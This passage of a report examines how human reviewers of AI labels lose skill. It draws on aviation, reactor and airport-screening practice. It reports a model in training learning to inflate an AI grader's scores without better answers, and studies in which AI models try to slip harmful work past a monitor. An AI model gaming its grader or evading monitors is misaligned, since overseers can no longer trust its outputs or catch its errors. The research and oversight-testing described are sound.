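The paper's formulas can be extended to give some idea of how much worse an unnoticed failure could be if the checker's output turned into random noise and reviewers kept giving it as much weight as it used to deserve. The paper does not include this calculation.

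| Checker before it failed | Errors caught in a known outage | Errors caught if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 75.0% | 62% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 23% |
| Most informative | 21.5% | 7% |

Reviewers who trusted the best checker do almost as badly as people who flag 5% of the work at random. Their false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so if errors are rare, the number of flags looks about normal and nobody sees a reason to start rebuilding skill.

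A grader that stays the same can become less useful as the model it grades is trained. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the small model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both graders' scores rose until around step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score had dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

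Sonnet makes mistakes too, but a constant bias in either grader could not make one score fall while the other rose. The model in training probably learned to raise GPT-4o mini's scores without writing better answers. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step. With about half the criteria dropped, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes more generally that a reward model that is accurate on fixed examples may not stay informative as the model in training changes.

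A labeler can also change because its supplier updates it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of answers with human labels and having the AI judge rescore them regularly. Since the answers and labels stay the same, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels indicates that the judge has changed. When Li swapped one version of Google's Gemini for another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. It can therefore catch one kind of failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it would have detected nothing in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the grader would have kept scoring the old answers the same way.

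OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality went wrong in a real product. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI labeler produced the scores.

No test or training metric revealed that ChatGPT was overusing the word "goblin". Its use of the word rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI discovered this because a safety researcher had run into a few goblins and asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The increase didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI first connected the habit to the Nerdy personality after GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase. GPT-5.5 started training before the company had found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's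 coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately.

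## Ways to keep reviewers' judgment in practice, and to test it

A company can pay to prevent its reviewers from losing skill or failing to gain it, but the third point of dispute is whether it can do so at a reasonable cost. Bainbridge thought prevention was possible and proposed several remedies.

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, the company must provide simulator practice instead. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a plant, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Still pictures of the control panel can teach operators to detect some faults. If a fault shows up only as a change over time, they need a simulator that shows those changes.

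Labeling is easy to simulate, because judging an old comparison with the AI's label hidden is the same task as judging a new one. But a single pair doesn't show how the model's answers change over time. To practice noticing that answers are getting longer from week to week, a reviewer needs several hundred of them in the order the model produced them.

No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. For example, trainers could simulate rare events that they knew about but the operators didn't.

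Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. People often suggested keeping operators alert by artificially giving them more to respond to, and she thought this was the wrong way to do it.

### Advice to airlines, and what came of it

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, responded to a rise in manual flying errors with a one-page, non-binding safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low because, the FAA explained, continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills.

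Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), based partly on visits to nine randomly chosen airlines. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of those restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. The FAA didn't know whether its alert had led to any additional practice.

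The auditors found a similar problem with tests. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told them that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making a mistake while being graded. The testing requirements allowed this, so a pilot could pass without showing much manual skill.

The FAA had by then adopted a rule requiring airlines to train pilots in certain manual maneuvers by 2019, including how to respond when airspeed readings become unreliable. For everyday flying, it only issued recommendations. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports another alert urging airlines to give pilots more manual flying, and a later alert (FAA, 2022) is also a recommendation. European airlines' policies varied just as widely, according to their regulator, EASA. Some required full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off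 whenever possible below a certain altitude.

### Minimum practice for pilots and reactor operators

Regulators can also require a minimum amount of practice. *Pilot qualification*, a section of the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets a minimum for airline pilots. The eCFR's nuclear rules require more of power reactor operators.

| | Airline pilots | Power reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
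| Minimum practice | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in the same type of airplane or a simulator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |
| To return after falling short | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, one with a simulated engine failure | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a complete tour of the plant |

Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year and practice a list of events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They can use a simulator to practice events that don't occur at the plant.

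Unlike the FAA's advice, these rules set minimums that an inspector can count. But people can meet a minimum without practicing the skill that matters. The 16 working airline pilots in Casner's simulator study presumably took off and landed often enough to satisfy the 90-day rule, yet 15 made significant errors without the flight computer. A reactor operator could likewise spend most of a shift watching a plant run normally. The annual test and the list of rare events are useful because they cover situations that don't come up on a quiet shift.

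### What a minimum would cost for labels

A reactor operator's minimum of seven 8-hour shifts a quarter is 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time worker's quarter. At the twenty-rater company, where a rater judges 1,000 comparisons in a 40-hour week, that is 1,400 comparisons per rater each quarter, or about 108 a week. If all twenty people stay, their practice takes a little over two full-time jobs, about 11% of the almost 19 jobs the AI labeler saved. If only one full-time reviewer remains, practice takes about half a day a week. Nobody has shown that this minimum is right for raters, but the company could afford one of that size.

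The company should choose these comparisons at random from everything the assistant produces and have reviewers judge them without seeing the AI's label. Reviewers then see the ordinary cases that routing had kept from them and stay familiar with how the assistant currently writes. The company also gets a small check on the errors that the AI makes confidently and routing misses. Because the AI may be right more often than the reviewer on easy cases, its label should stay in the training data unless a closer look favors the reviewer's.

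These closer looks could take more work than the practice itself. If reviewers are right 86% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, twenty reviewers would produce roughly 380 disputes a week. The company could choose to settle only some of them, but reviewers would then get less feedback to learn from.

Reviewers may also resent the extra work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline answers were graded fairly. The workshops explored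 how people experienced the work, so they aren't evidence of which approach catches the most errors. Still, a company that wants careful practice should give reviewers enough time for it and explain its purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A reviewer could do the 56 hours each quarter as a week and a half of ordinary labeling. Reading more than 1,000 answers in a row would make trends easier to notice, but the reviewer would go almost three months without practice, and someone else would have to cover the hard cases in the meantime. The Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms effectively rotated its doctors for three years, and their unaided detection held steady, but they probably did far more than 11% of their examinations without AI.

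### Judging before seeing the AI's label

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing the first judgment and leaves a record of both. A company can then measure how much the AI's labels shift its reviewers' answers, without needing a separate unaided group like the one in the experiment with 410 annotators.

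The record also shows whether reviewers defer to the AI too readily. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 pairs with known answers, then changes 12 judgments after seeing the AI's labels, seven from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The score rises by only two points, but the company can see that the reviewer gave up five correct answers.

If reviewers judge every case from scratch, though, the AI saves them no time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Reviewers in a hurry could also enter a careless first answer and wait for the AI's.

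This adds much less work for the uncertain cases routed to people, since a reviewer has to judge those anyway. The company only has to hide the AI's label until the reviewer has answered. It can still show the sources the AI found, which helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, at least before they had much practice.

### False threats in real luggage

Reviewers who judge every case independently can still miss errors because errors are rare, so one response is to plant some. Many airports use a similar method, in which a system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the planted image. Each screener gets a score, and seeing threats more often should make screeners less likely to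 miss a real one.

To test how reliable and valid these scores are, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). The system put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags.

Some planted images are harder than others, so a short run of them may say more about luck than skill. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it rises when a test becomes k times as long:

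new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Four times as many images would give about 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first impression but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach 0.7. Screeners were catching more of the fakes, so their scores bunched near the top and became harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled, or they may have started recognizing the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year.

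The scores did predict how screeners handled real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for planted images. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking the same reviewers over time, than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

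If a company planted errors in 2.9% of labels, a reviewer checking 500 labels a week would see 100 planted errors in about seven weeks. A reviewer checking only 60 a week would need more than a year, so the company would have to plant more errors or pool reviewers' scores. The company also has to have convincing errors written and keep them out of the training data. It should also measure how often reviewers flag good labels as errors. The airport's system didn't measure false alarms, so screeners could raise their scores by pressing the button more often.

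### How planted errors differ from a machine that fails on purpose

Planted errors are closer to the simulated rare events Bainbridge recommended than to the deliberate failures she warned against. When airports test screeners with a fake gun, the X-ray machine works normally and the screeners find out at once that the gun was fake.

Telling reviewers which errors were planted keeps them from overestimating the AI labeler's error rate. If the labeler gets 1% of labels wrong and the company plants errors in another 2.9%, about three-quarters of the errors reviewers see are planted. Reviewers who didn't know this would conclude that the labeler was wrong almost 4% of the time and would trust it less than they should.

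Telling reviewers whether an error they flagged was planted carries a smaller risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing in it was planted. A reviewer could likewise flag a bad label, learn that it wasn't a planted error, and then accept it.

### Faults nobody thought to plant

Planted errors test only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error someone chose to plant. A company might plant invented citations and dangerous drug doses, and its reviewers might learn to catch nearly all of them, but their scores would not show whether they would notice an assistant becoming more flattering. Testing could even make their reviews worse if they began to look only for the kinds of error they expected on the test.

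Planted errors are more useful when reviewers can't predict them, but they cover only the faults the test designer has imagined. The Department of Transportation's auditors cite a NASA study that gave pilots emergencies both in the predictable form airlines often use for training and in less predictable conditions. It found that responses pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. A company can vary its planted errors, take some from past failures, and have people outside the reviewing team write others. It could also plant a trend, such as a batch of 300 labels that favor longer answers slightly too often, with no single label that looks wrong.

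US airports provide examples of how such testing can fail. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined the airport screening agency's tests. When some airports got new X-ray machines, software problems forced the agency to turn off planted images for an extended period. In fiscal 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no planted-image results. The agency had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and it didn't analyze the results for national trends. GAO later recorded that the agency had acted on its recommendation to collect complete data.

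GAO reported that the agency found the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programs unreliable after an independent contractor ran tests. In a later audit, also titled *Aviation Security*, GAO criticized the agency for not choosing covert tests by risk, which left it with limited assurance that it was testing for the most likely threats.

No AI developer is known to publish how often its label reviewers catch planted errors, or to require a minimum amount of unaided practice. Mitchell and colleagues examined guidance from Anthropic, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business on overseeing AI agents and concluded that it overlooks the overseers' needs.

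Some researchers test safeguards by having AI models try to slip harmful work past a monitor, which passes suspicious outputs to human auditors. Gan and Gan point out that these procedures rely on the auditor always recognizing a successful attack. They suggest testing whether auditors do so by giving them the attacks as planted errors.

### Testing people with and without the checker

In Gan and Gan's measurement protocol, a company first specifies the kind of error reviewers must catch and the information they would still have if the AI checker failed. It then tests reviewers on new cases, with and without the checker. Independent experts determine the right answers, or the company plants errors in work it has already verified. The company counts false alarms as well as misses, and also tests the checker alone.

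At the middle organization in Gan and Gan's simulation, the checker alone would catch 80% of errors with 5% false alarms, and reviewers who use it perfectly catch 91%. If a real company's reviewers catch only 80% with such a checker, they are adding nothing to it. They may be deferring to it or missing the same errors. If the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", that would also explain part of the shortfall, because reviewers can't see how sure it was.

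Repeating the checker's own test on recent work can reveal a failure that nobody has announced. Repeating the reviewers' unaided test shows how much skill they keep:

next score = share that survives × current score + gain from practice and training

Here the score measures human skill in the units of Gan and Gan's model. With enough repeated tests and good records of practice, a company can estimate the share of skill that reviewers retain and how much each kind of practice adds. It can then use the reserve rule to calculate how much skill its reviewers need before a failure.

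Gan and Gan suggest companies could borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers must be able to catch, not on hours.

### How rough a test of 200 cases is

A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's skill (d′). For a reviewer who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the 95% range for the catch rate, at the same false-alarm rate, runs from about 32% to 68%. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 narrows the range to about 37% to 63%, because most of the uncertainty in the smaller test comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from only about five false alarms.

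The smaller test is enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 90% of errors, but not to detect a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a reviewer at the middle organization who stops practicing loses 0.37 units of skill in one period, while the standard error of a single measurement is about 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a company would have to test almost 40 such reviewers before and after that period for the average loss to exceed the margin of error. After four periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.18 units, and testing four reviewers would be enough. Small companies may therefore learn more from testing once a year than from comparing monthly results.

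### A trial that introduces the tool in random order

Even a precise test can't show why reviewers' scores have fallen. They might be practicing less, the work might have become harder, or the best reviewers might have left. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which every team eventually gets the AI checker, but in random order. Researchers would test everyone beforehand, record how much each team practices and relies on the tool, and regularly test people without it. During the rollout, they could compare teams that have used the tool for different lengths of time with teams still waiting for it.

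Waiting for the tool to fail on its own would be less informative, because a difficult new kind of work might cause both the failure and the reviewers' mistakes. The researchers could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it replaces the lost practice.

Gan and Gan list in advance three results that would count against their account. If reviewers' unaided skill holds steady although they practice less, skill may hardly fade in that kind of work. If modest training preserves that skill, relying on the checker need not leave the company with weak reviewers. And if reviewers and the checker miss the same errors, the model should not add their evidence together.

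The trial would be slow and fairly expensive. If ten teams started using the tool one per quarter, the first would have used it for 27 months when the last began. The company would forgo the tool's savings on the teams still waiting, and 27 months might still be too short to show what happens when people who never labeled without AI replace the first reviewers.
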